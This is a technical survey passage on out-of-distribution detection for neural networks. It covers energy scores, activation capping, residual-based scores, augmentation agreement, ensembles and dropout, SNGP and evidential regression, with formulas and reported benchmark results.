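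Suppose one network gives an image the logits (10, 2, 1) and another gives it (3, −5, −6). Every logit is 7 lower in the second network, so both assign the classes the same probabilities, roughly 99.95%, 0.03% and 0.01%. They have the same cross-entropy loss on this image whatever its label, but the first gives it an energy of about −10 and the second about −3. The loss alone therefore does not determine the energy. Because the shift $c(x)$ can differ from one input to the next, a classifier with exactly the same predicted probabilities could have energies that rank the inputs in any order.

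Before the energy score appeared, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that shifting the logits leaves a classifier unchanged but alters the density. They used this freedom to build a model of the data. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, considered a related family of models that treat the sum of the exponentiated logits as a measure of certainty, and concluded that this sum is meaningless as an uncertainty estimate after cross-entropy training alone. Yixuan Li, a co-author of the energy paper, has since acknowledged in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) that energy does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood.

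To make energy a density, training has to fit the inputs as well as the labels. The joint log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

Cross-entropy training maximises only the first. Grathwohl and colleagues add the second, whose gradient with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\!\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}\right] - \frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}.$$

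Following this gradient lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images $x'$ drawn from the model's own density. Shifting all of an input's logits by an amount that varies between inputs now makes a difference, although adding the same constant to every logit for every input still does not. Drawing the images is difficult. The method repeatedly moves the pixels towards lower energy while adding a little noise, and after a limited number of steps the images follow the model's density only approximately. The resulting model, JEM, classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary WideResNet.

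Burapacheep and Li restrict the features instead. Their network scales every feature vector to length 1 and learns a direction $\mu_c$ for each class $c$. They assume that the features of each class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere, with the same spread $\tau$ for every class. With equally common classes, it follows that

$$\tau\log\sum_c e^{\mu_c^\top z/\tau} = \tau\log p(z) + \text{constant}.$$

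The left-hand side is an energy score with its sign reversed, so under these assumptions energy does rank feature vectors by density. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method had an average FPR95 of 15.3% on far-OOD data, compared with 38.4% for ordinary energy. But its loss fits only the labels, and nothing forces the features to follow the assumed distribution. Lee and colleagues' Gaussian argument for the Mahalanobis score also assumes a feature distribution that training doesn't enforce. The method also requires retraining the network, so the improvement may come from better features rather than from the score's link to density.

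A model trained to represent density isn't necessarily a better detector anyway. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Liu and colleagues list an AUROC of 91% on house numbers for plain energy and 67% for JEM's density. On CIFAR-100 images, the figures are 87% and 67%. The networks differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the results count against the idea that energy works because it tracks density. Grathwohl and colleagues report an AUROC of only 5% on house numbers for Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, meaning that it nearly always gave them a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. As in feature space, ranking by density is optimal when OOD inputs are spread evenly. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that, for images, this means uniform pixel noise, which is nothing like photographs of new objects.

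A likelier explanation of energy's success is the way networks learn. The final layer computes each logit as $\ell_k = w_k^\top z$ plus a constant, where $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$. For one training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)z$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The $p_k$ and the $y_k$ each sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks it towards zero. As the sum approaches zero, the average logit becomes nearly the same for every input, which removes most of the freedom to add an arbitrary $c(x)$.

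With the average logit roughly fixed, energy reflects how far the largest logits rise above it. These logits can keep rising after the largest softmax probability has reached almost 100%. Long feature vectors tend to produce large logits, and in the networks that Sun and colleagues studied, ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images. One of Liu and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this account. They divided the logits by a temperature $T$, which gives the score $-T\log\sum_k e^{\ell_k/T}$. For large $T$, this score is approximately a constant minus the average logit. Raising $T$ from 1 to 1,000 made ID and OOD energies harder to tell apart, as expected if the average logit carries little information. On this account, energy measures confidence on a scale that doesn't saturate, but it will still miss unfamiliar inputs that produce large logits.

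### Altering the activations first

Some methods keep the energy formula but change the features, also called activations, before the final layer turns them into logits. ReAct caps every activation at a threshold, because OOD inputs often produce a few extremely large ones. ASH sets activations below a chosen percentile to zero, and SCALE multiplies every activation by an exponential factor.

Capping activations can help the energy score separate ID from OOD inputs. Suppose an ID input has activations (2, 2, 2, 2), an OOD input has (0, 0, 0, 8), and the predicted class gives each activation a weight of 1. Both inputs have a logit of 8 for that class, so if their other logits are small, their energies are nearly equal. Capping activations at 3 leaves the ID input's logit at 8 and lowers the OOD input's to 3.

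On the ResNet-50 that Burapacheep and Li tested, ReAct and ASH helped considerably. Average FPR95 on far-OOD data was 38.4% with energy alone, 26.3% with ReAct and 19.5% with ASH. The gains were smaller on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, where FPR95 fell from 60.6% with energy alone to 55.9% with ReAct and 53.0% with ASH. Energy alone did worse on NINCO than the softmax baseline it was meant to replace, which scored 56.9%.

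The rules depend on what typical activations look like. ReLU networks replace negative values with zero, which leaves many zeros and a few large values, so deleting the smallest ones does little harm. Many vision transformers end in layer normalisation, which centres and rescales each feature vector, leaving activations spread roughly symmetrically around zero. A strongly negative activation can then affect a logit as much as a strongly positive one, but a rule that deletes everything below a percentile removes it. Yang and colleagues, who introduced CORE, found that ASH's AUROC on ImageNet fell from 83.7% on a ResNet-50 to 36.8% on a vision transformer, where energy alone had 79.3%. ReAct reached 81.8% on the same transformer, so capping activations seems to transfer better than deleting them.

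### Adding back what the classifier discards

The energy score depends only on the logits, so adjusting its formula cannot recover information that the logits don't contain. For example, a classifier might receive three features, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1, 0) for "cat". The inputs (5, 1, 8) and (5, 1, −8) then both have logits of 5 and 1, so any score based on the logits gives them the same value. The third feature doesn't affect the logits, but it may still distinguish dogs from aeroplanes.

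ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines energy with the length of a residual, a part of the feature vector that has little effect on the logits. Yang and colleagues describe this part as lying in the classifier's null space, the directions that affect no logit. In the example, the residual is the third feature. A longer residual counts as evidence that the input is OOD. On Burapacheep and Li's ResNet-50, ViM had an average far-OOD FPR95 of 24.7%, well below energy's 38.4%, but on NINCO its 62.3% was slightly worse than energy's 60.6%. Residual length alone can't separate the two inputs above, because it is 8 for both.

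CORE (short for "confidence and residual") uses the residual's direction. Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class and $w_{\hat y}$ its weight vector. CORE splits the feature vector into a part parallel to $w_{\hat y}$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$z_\parallel = \frac{z^\top w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat y}, \qquad z_\perp = z - z_\parallel$$

For each class $c$, it averages $z_\perp$ over the training images and scales the result to length 1, giving a typical residual direction $\mu_\perp^{(c)}$. It then measures how closely a new input's residual matches the typical direction of the class that the network predicts:

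$$r(x) = \cos\big(z_\perp,\ \mu_\perp^{(\hat y)}\big)$$

If the residuals of training dogs typically point along (0, 0, 1), the input (5, 1, 8) has $r = 0.99$ and (5, 1, −8) has $r = -0.99$. Energy and the cosine have different scales, so CORE standardises each with its mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ID training data. With higher values meaning OOD, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{E(x)-m_E}{\sigma_E} - \frac{r(x)-m_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

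The paper tested the parts separately on five combinations of network and ID dataset. Energy alone had an average AUROC of 80.6%, the residual score alone 81.3% and their sum 84.9%. Energy did better than the residual score on CIFAR-100 but worse on ImageNet. Estimating one direction per class also takes little data, since about 13 training images per class gave an AUROC within 0.8 points of the result with the full ImageNet training set.

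The two scores come from orthogonal subspaces, but this separates them less than Yang and colleagues claim when they argue that the scores fail nearly independently. The classifier discards $z_\perp$ only when computing the predicted class's logit, and $z_\perp$ can still affect the other logits. In the example, $z_\perp$ is (0, 1, 8), and its second entry determines the cat logit, which enters the energy. Orthogonal parts of a vector can also vary together from one input to the next, and the paper reports correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between the two scores in two settings. The sum can also miss an input that is unusual in only one respect, contrary to what the paper suggests, because a very low energy can offset an atypical residual. The residual is least useful when a new class closely resembles a known one and shares its typical direction. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as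 the OOD data, CORE's AUROC on a ResNet-18 was 77.4%, below the 79.2% of energy alone.

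## Scores based on augmented copies of the input

Distance and energy scores are computed from a single version of an input, while augmentation scores also use how the network's output changes when the input is altered. For a photograph, the detector makes copies by cropping, flipping, rotating or adding noise, and runs the network on each one. A network that has learned to recognise dogs should give similar outputs for every copy of a dog photograph. An aeroplane may resemble a dog only because of an accidental detail, such as a patch of texture that a crop removes, so the outputs for its copies are more likely to conflict.

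### The variance over copies

Let $t_1, \dots, t_m$ be the transformations and $p(x)$ the vector of class probabilities. The simplest score is the variance of the predictions around their mean:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\lVert p(t_j(x)) - \bar p\,\big\rVert^2, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(t_j(x))$$

The same formula works with feature vectors in place of probabilities. Suppose the cat-and-dog network gives these invented probabilities of "dog" to four copies of each picture:

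| Picture | Original | Flipped | Cropped | Blurred | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.0003 |
| Aeroplane | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.2125 |

The softmax baseline cannot separate the two originals, but the variance differs by a factor of about 700. (The score is twice the variance of the "dog" probability, because the "cat" probability varies by the same amount.)

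*What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (2024) instead averages the confidence over the original and several corrupted copies, because corruption can sharply change the confidence on some OOD inputs. If confidence means the largest probability, the average is 0.95 for the dog and 0.80 for the aeroplane, so averaging also helps here. However, it ignores changes of label. The blurred aeroplane adds a confidence of 0.90 to the average even though the network now classifies it as a cat.

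### Agreement at test time

Some detectors apply this idea to a finished classifier. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, compared the outputs for an image and a transformed copy using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(x,t) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(t(x))}$$

For the flipped copies in the table, this is about 0.003 for the dog and 0.70 for the aeroplane. Their transformations were a horizontal flip, a slight blur, conversion to grey, higher contrast and a brightness correction, none of which should change what a photograph shows.

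To combine the five, they trained a small network on the logits of the original and all its copies to predict whether the classifier was wrong. Training the network to detect new classes requires examples, so they used images from another dataset or held back some of the known classes. The combined detector has the same weakness as detectors trained on auxiliary outliers, because future OOD inputs may not resemble the examples.

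*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) tested agreement without such training on audio. It masked parts of each recording and measured the squared difference between the classifier's predictions before and after. The average AUROC over four tasks was 56.9% with one masked copy, 59.3% with five and 60.1% with twenty, compared with 55.3% for the softmax baseline. Even the best of these results is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

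More recent work uses much smaller changes. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that a tiny perturbation lowers a network's confidence more easily on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, and reports its best results on near-OOD data. The contrast weakens as the number of classes grows, because confidence on ID inputs becomes less stable too. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead uses agreement between copies to judge which predictions to trust while a model adapts to new data.

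### Recognising the transformation

A network can also learn from the transformations themselves, with no class labels. In 2018, Golan and El-Yaniv, in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, trained a network to identify which of 72 transformations had produced an image. The 72 came from combining two flip settings, nine shifts and four rotations. To recognise that a car is upside down, the network has to learn how cars normally look, and that knowledge should be less useful for a frog. A simple version of their score is

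$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{72}\sum_{j=1}^{72} q_j(t_j(x)),$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that the network gives to transformation $j$. The score is high when the network often fails to recognise what happened to the image.

Each experiment trained on a single CIFAR-10 class and treated the other nine as OOD. The average AUROC was 86.0%, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method tested. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, the average was 88.8%, compared with 52.5% for the best earlier method.

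A year later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added rotation prediction to an ordinary classifier. Their score combines low confidence in the class with the average rotation loss,

$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \log q_r(R_r(x)),$$

where $R_r$ rotates the image by $r$ = 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. If the network gives the correct rotation a probability of 0.9 each time, the loss is about 0.11. If it can only guess, the loss is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the average AUROC over eight OOD datasets rose from 91.4% for the softmax baseline to 96.2%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100 images, from 87.2% to 90.9%. A new kind of animal usually has a recognisable upright position too, which probably makes near-OOD images harder to detect this way.

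Rotation alone also did poorly on 30 ImageNet classes tested one at a time, with an average AUROC of 65.3%. Adding shifts, resizing and a layer that compares distant parts of the image raised the average to 85.7%.

### Contrasting shifted instances

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI* (short for "contrasting shifted instances"), started from contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise copies of the same image:

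1. Make two copies of each training image with random crops, flips and colour changes.
2. Train the network to make the feature vectors of the two copies point in similar directions, and those of different images point in different directions.

CSI rotates every image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and treats the results as four different images, so the network learns to separate an upright dog from the same dog on its side. An extra output learns to predict the rotation.

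At test time, CSI rotates the input in the same four ways. For each rotation $R$, it compares the feature vector $z(R(x))$ with those of the training images $x_i$, rotated in the same way:

$$s(x) = -\sum_R\Big[a_R\,\lVert z(R(x))\rVert\,\max_i \cos\big(z(R(x)),\,z(R(x_i))\big) + b_R\,\ell_R(R(x))\Big]$$

Here $\ell_R$ is the logit for the correct rotation, and the constants $a_R$ and $b_R$ put the rotations on a common scale. CSI then averages the score over random crops and colour changes. The score is low when the copies resemble the training data and the network classifies their rotations correctly. It has no term for disagreement between copies.

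In one-class tests, the average AUROC was 94.3% on CIFAR-10, up from an earlier best of 90.1%; 89.6% on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories, up from 79.8%; and 91.6% on the 30 ImageNet classes, up from 85.7%. The earlier figures all came from methods that predict rotations and shifts.

Much of the improvement came from training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary contrastive learning reached 87.9% with averaging over copies. The CSI network reached 91.3% from a single copy without the rotation terms, and the full score added three points. The length of the feature vector, which Sun and colleagues removed from their nearest-neighbour score, was more useful here than similarity to the nearest training image. Tack and colleagues also tried the variance of this length over copies as a score, which worked well but not as well as the length.

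### Departure from a learned symmetry

Kaur and colleagues' method, iDECODe, measures whether the output changes in the way it should. A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input by $g$ changes its output by a known transformation $g'$:

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

If a dog moves to the left of a photograph, for example, a box drawn around it should move left as well. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same, as the label "dog" should. A network that learns such a rule from augmented training data may follow it only for inputs similar to those data. iDECODe draws $n$ random transformations $g_i$ and adds up the departures from the rule:

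$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(M(g_i(x)),\; g_i'(M(x))\big)$$

$M$ is the trained model, and $L$ is a loss that measures the difference between the actual and expected outputs. The method draws transformations for calibration and test inputs from the same distribution, so conformal methods can turn the score into a p-value.

The main image experiment used a version close to transformation prediction. The network received an original image and a copy that had undergone random scaling, rotation and distortion, and estimated the parameters of the change. The squared error was the score. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROC was as follows:

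| OOD dataset | 1 copy | 5 copies | 20 copies | Softmax baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 92.9% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 87.9% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 96.9% | 99.98% | 99.97% | 83.5% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 79.5% | 86.0% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet objects | 82.2% | 88.0% | 89.6% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.6% | 78.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

More copies helped on almost every dataset because an OOD input may behave like an ID input under one transformation but is less likely to do so under many. But even with twenty copies, the score did worse than the softmax baseline on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD dataset. In one-class tests, iDECODe did better than CSI on CIFAR-10 when both used the same architecture (91.2% to 90.0%), but worse on CIFAR-100 (80.7% to 89.6%).

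Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, apply a similar test to diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. For a noisy image $x$, such a model estimates the direction $v(x)$ in which the image would become more probable. GEPC adds noise to the input, applies a flip, rotation or shift $P_g$, computes the direction and transforms it back. It then averages the squared difference over transformations and noise levels:

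$$\big\lVert P_g^{-1}v(P_g x) - v(x)\big\rVert^2$$

If an image and its mirror image are equally probable in the training distribution, the exact direction for the flipped image is the flip of the original's direction, and the difference is zero. Training enforces this rule only where training images are common, so the model may not follow it for OOD inputs. The paper reports AUROCs competitive with or better than those of other diffusion-based detectors. It also derives a lower bound on the average difference for OOD data, but the bound can be zero, which is unavoidable because a model that followed the rule everywhere would give every input a score of zero.

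### When the copies are misleading

Disagreement between augmented copies cannot flag a plain black picture as OOD. Flipping or rotating the picture leaves it unchanged, so the variance over those copies is zero. A rotation predictor, however, has a high loss on this picture. It gives all four rotated copies the same output, and because its four probabilities add up to 1, the average loss is at least $\log 4$. The same applies to other OOD inputs that look the same when rotated, which may be why Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation score did so well on textures, where AUROC rose from 87.9% to 97.4%.

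The advantage disappears when the ID inputs are symmetric. Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network to tell handwritten 8s from their mirror images, and its AUROC against 3s was only 64.6% because a mirrored 8 still looks like an 8, which left the network little to learn. With 3s as the ID data and 8s as OOD, the AUROC was 95.7%. For the network trained on 8s, replacing the flip with a seven-pixel shift raised the AUROC to 91.9%. Similarly, Tack and colleagues found that when the ID data were textures, CSI did worse than ordinary contrastive learning with rotations but better with added noise.

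Predictions can also be stable across copies of an OOD input that isn't symmetric. The cat-and-dog network may classify every copy of a wolf image as a dog with high confidence, or it may give near-uniform predictions for every copy. Kaur and colleagues point out that near-uniform predictions also agree with one another, and they got relatively poor results when they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss.

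ID inputs cause false alarms when a transformation changes their meaning. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a tight crop may remove the dog from a photograph. Tack and colleagues trained with crops covering 8% to 100% of the image but fixed the crop size at 54% at test time, because extreme crops made the score noisier. Sometimes an input's orientation makes it unusual. *RECON* (2025) learns which poses are typical of an object and gives a high score to improbable ones, such as an upside-down chair, which a rotation-invariant detector would accept.

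Training for invariance can also weaken agreement scores. These scores need a model that is stable on ID inputs but unstable on OOD inputs, and such training can make it stable on both. In Tack and colleagues' one-class CIFAR-10 test, training the network to ignore rotation cut AUROC from 87.9% to 76.5%, while training it to distinguish rotations raised AUROC to 94.3%. Their score measured familiarity rather than disagreement, so the drop suggests that invariance also removes information that other scores use.

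The right transformation depends on the data and is hard to choose without OOD examples. On one time-series dataset, *TS-OOD* (2025) measured an average AUROC of 76% for contrastive models trained with magnitude changes and 61% for models trained with added jitter. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found across 56 models that training recipes affect other detectors too.

### The cost of extra copies

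A score based on $m$ copies needs $m$ forward passes through the network. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, Golan and El-Yaniv's 72 transformed copies take 0.72 seconds to process one after another. Processing the copies in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation.

The first few copies usually help most. In Kaur and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, going from one copy to five added 5.4 points of AUROC, while going from five to twenty added only 1.9. CSI improved from 92.2% to 94.1% on one-class CIFAR-10 when the number of copies rose from 4 to 40, which took ten times the computation. *SEVA* (2025), a method for adapting models to new data, avoids this linear growth in computation by using a single training step to approximate the effect of many random changes to the features. But an OOD detector that compares real copies of an image still has to run the network on each one.

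## Learned variance and other model uncertainty

Some detectors measure the model's uncertainty, either from a variance that the network predicts or from the disagreement between several networks. Unlike augmentation scores, they don't alter the input. Much of this work comes from regression, where the output is a number, such as the distance to an object in a photograph, so there are no class scores from which to compute an energy score.

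### A network that predicts a variance

An ordinary regression network outputs one number per input. A variance head is a second output, so the network predicts both a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which together describe a Gaussian distribution for the answer $y$. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one example is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

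A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the first term, so predicting a huge variance everywhere does not minimise the loss. The examples do not need uncertainty labels.

To find the best variance at a given input, hold the mean fixed and write $v$ for the variance and $m$ for the expected squared error at that input. The expected loss is $\frac12\log v + \frac{m}{2v}$, and its derivative is $\frac{v-m}{2v^2}$. This is negative when $v$ is below $m$ and positive when $v$ is above it, so the minimum is at $v=m$:

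$$\sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]-\mu(x)\big)^2$$

If the mean is also correct, the last term is zero and the variance equals the noise in the labels. Suppose half the labels at some input are 1 and half are 3, and the network predicts a mean of 2. The expected squared error is 1. Predicting a variance of 1 gives an expected loss of 0.50, compared with 0.82 for a variance of 4 and 1.31 for a variance of 0.25.

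This argument works only where there are training data. Training minimises the average loss $\int p(x)\,L(x)\,dx$, where $L(x)$ is the expected loss at $x$ and $p$ is the density of the training inputs. Where $p(x)=0$, the predicted variance can take any value without changing the average. A network that correctly predicts a variance of 1 throughout the training data and 0.01 everywhere else has the lowest possible loss, so more training would not correct the low variance far from the data.

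Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, tested how learned variance responds to unfamiliar images. They trained a depth-estimation network on Make3D, a set of photographs with laser-measured depths, and then gave it photographs of rooms from another dataset, NYUv2. The average predicted variance was 0.485 on new Make3D images and 0.461 on the rooms. Rooms are shallow, and predicted variance tends to be higher at larger depths, so the shallower scenes may explain some of the drop. In a similar experiment on classifying pixels, the corresponding measure rose from 0.111 on familiar street scenes to 0.264 on rooms. The training loss allows these measures to either rise or fall on unfamiliar images.

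Learning the variance also affects the predicted mean. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\mu$ is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$, so examples with a high predicted variance have less influence on the mean. In Kendall and Gal's experiments, this weighting helped reduce relative depth error on Make3D from 0.167 to 0.149. But *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library with its own benchmarks, reports that learning the mean and variance together can make the mean worse. On a dataset of concrete samples, a network that predicted only the mean did better than those that also predicted a spread.

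### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The noise in the labels 1 and 3 is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many examples the network trains on at that input. A variance head estimates only this kind. The kind that matters for OOD detection is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. Estimating it requires comparing different models that fit the training data.

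The most direct way is to train $M$ networks, each with its own mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, and treat them as an equal mixture. The variance of the mixture splits into two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{mean of the variances}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

In an ensemble whose networks each predict a mean and a variance, the mean of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and their sum is the total variance. Suppose three networks all predict a variance of 0.5 at two inputs. At a familiar input their means are 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, so the variance of the means is (0 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.007, and the total is 0.507. At an unfamiliar input their means are 1, 4 and 7, so the variance of the means is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 =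 6, and the total is 6.5. A single network would give a variance of 0.5 at both inputs.

For OOD detection, the variance of the networks' means is usually a better score than the total variance. If the networks agreed about an ID input with very noisy labels and all predicted a variance of 9, its total variance would exceed 6.5 even though the input was familiar.

Classifiers have a similar decomposition, in which the epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks both give "dog" a probability of 50%, this difference is zero. If one gives "dog" 95% and the other 5%, the average prediction is still 50% but the difference is 0.49. The score therefore separates disagreement between models from uncertainty between known labels that the models share, which partly answers Li and colleagues' complaint that uncertainty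 doesn't distinguish this shared uncertainty from novelty.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends an ensemble of five networks. Each starts from different random weights and is trained on all the data in a different order. Training each network on a different random sample of the data instead made the results worse.

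They trained such ensembles on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. As they added networks, the entropy of the average prediction on letters rose, as it should for unknown classes. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An ensemble can thus fail as a single classifier does, when an unfamiliar input looks so much like a known class that every network makes the same mistake.

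Their main competitor was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout reduces overfitting by setting randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this at test time, runs the same input through the network many times and measures how much the outputs vary. It needs only one trained network, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that users can apply it to an existing model by switching dropout on. But in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' tests, it gave confident predictions for some letters, and for everyday objects when they trained the network on house numbers.

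Kendall and Gal used 50 dropout passes in their depth experiment, which can make prediction 50 times slower. Unlike the predicted variance, the variance across passes rose on unfamiliar images:

| Training data | Variance across passes, Make3D | Variance across passes, NYUv2 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | 7.73 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | 2.78 | 4.87 |

The rooms have the higher average variance in both rows. But the network trained on all the data has a lower variance on unfamiliar rooms (4.87) than the other network has on familiar images (7.73). A threshold chosen for one network would therefore not work for the other, so each network needs its own calibration set.

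Disagreement also depends on how varied the networks are. In *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles and dropout networks to separate two crescent-shaped classes in the plane. The networks all drew similar boundaries, so they agreed in two corners of the plane that contained no data, although many other boundaries would have fitted the data equally well. De Mathelin and colleagues attribute this to small initial weights and weight decay, which exclude solutions with large weights. They also point out that people usually tune these methods by their likelihood on held-out ID data, which barely distinguishes models that differ only away from that data.

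The method learns a distribution over weights that is as spread out as possible while keeping the training loss low. It ranked in the top three in every configuration of a benchmark with more than thirty competitors.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case where good training removes almost all disagreement between networks. A hidden coin flip determines whether the label at a certain point is 1 with probability 90% or 10%, and the available data contain no information about the coin. Young trained eight networks on many simulated problems of this kind. The best prediction is 50%, and every network learned it. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout. Agreement between networks therefore doesn't prove that the data are enough to determine the label's probability. The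 result doesn't apply directly to a deep ensemble trained on one dataset, because these networks were trained across many simulated problems.

### SNGP and distance-aware variance

SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), makes a single network's variance grow with distance by design. It replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. SNGP uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel on the features:

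$$k(z,z') = e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/(2r^2)}$$

Here $r$ is a length scale that determines how quickly the relation fades. With a single noise-free training example at distance $d$, the variance of the prediction is

$$1 - e^{-d^2/r^2}.$$

The variance is 0 at the example itself and rises towards 1, the value it would have with no data at all. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on the same method, describes the variance as proportional to distance, which is only loosely true because the variance levels off. At a distance of 2, the variance is 0.98 if the length scale $r$ is 1 but only 0.15 if $r$ is 5.

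Distance in feature space is no help if the network maps an aeroplane to the same features as a dog. SNGP therefore also limits how far each layer can stretch distances, a technique called spectral normalisation. Many networks consist of blocks that compute $x + g(x)$. If $g$ shrinks every distance to at most a fraction $c<1$ of its original size, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert (x+g(x)) - (x'+g(x'))\rVert \ge (1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

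so two different inputs can't end up with the same features. The guarantee weakens with depth, however. With $c=0.5$, ten blocks guarantee only about a thousandth of the original distance. And for images, the network preserves distances between raw pixels, which feature-based distance scores were designed to avoid.

SNGP nevertheless works well in practice. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 97.4% on Tiny ImageNet and 99.1% on house numbers, compared with 99.1% and 89.9% for ODIN. The score in that test was $K/(K+\sum_k e^{\ell_k})$, which ranks inputs in the same order as energy, so the features may have contributed as much to the result as the Gaussian process did. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, reports that SNGP matches deep ensembles in OOD detection with little more computation than one forward pass, but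 that a single SNGP model doesn't capture the uncertainty between the distinct solutions that separate training runs can reach.

### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, aimed to get both kinds of uncertainty from one pass through one network. Their network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $a$ and $b$, which define a distribution over possible means and variances, called the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Roughly, $\nu$ is the number of imaginary observations that support the mean. The outputs give

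$$\text{prediction}=\gamma,\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\frac{b}{a-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{b}{\nu(a-1)}.$$

Averaging over the possible means and variances gives a Student-t distribution for $y$, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. The loss is the negative log-likelihood under this distribution plus a multiple of $|y-\gamma|(2\nu+a)$, a penalty for assigning a lot of evidence to a wrong prediction.

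In early tests, the method's likelihoods on nine small regression datasets matched or beat those of ensembles, and prediction was about four times as fast. In a depth-estimation test, its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. When the network trained on indoor scenes was given outdoor driving scenes, its uncertainty rose about as clearly as it did for the other methods.

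The data can determine the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances, but not how it divides between them. The four outputs affect the Student-t distribution only through three quantities, $\gamma$, $a$ and the ratio $b(1+\nu)/(\nu a)$. For example, when $a=2$, the outputs $\nu=9$, $b=1.8$ and the outputs $\nu=1$, $b=1$ both give a ratio of 1, so they assign the same likelihood to every possible label. But the aleatoric and epistemic variances are 1.8 and 0.2 with $\nu=9$, and 1 and 1 with $\nu=1$.

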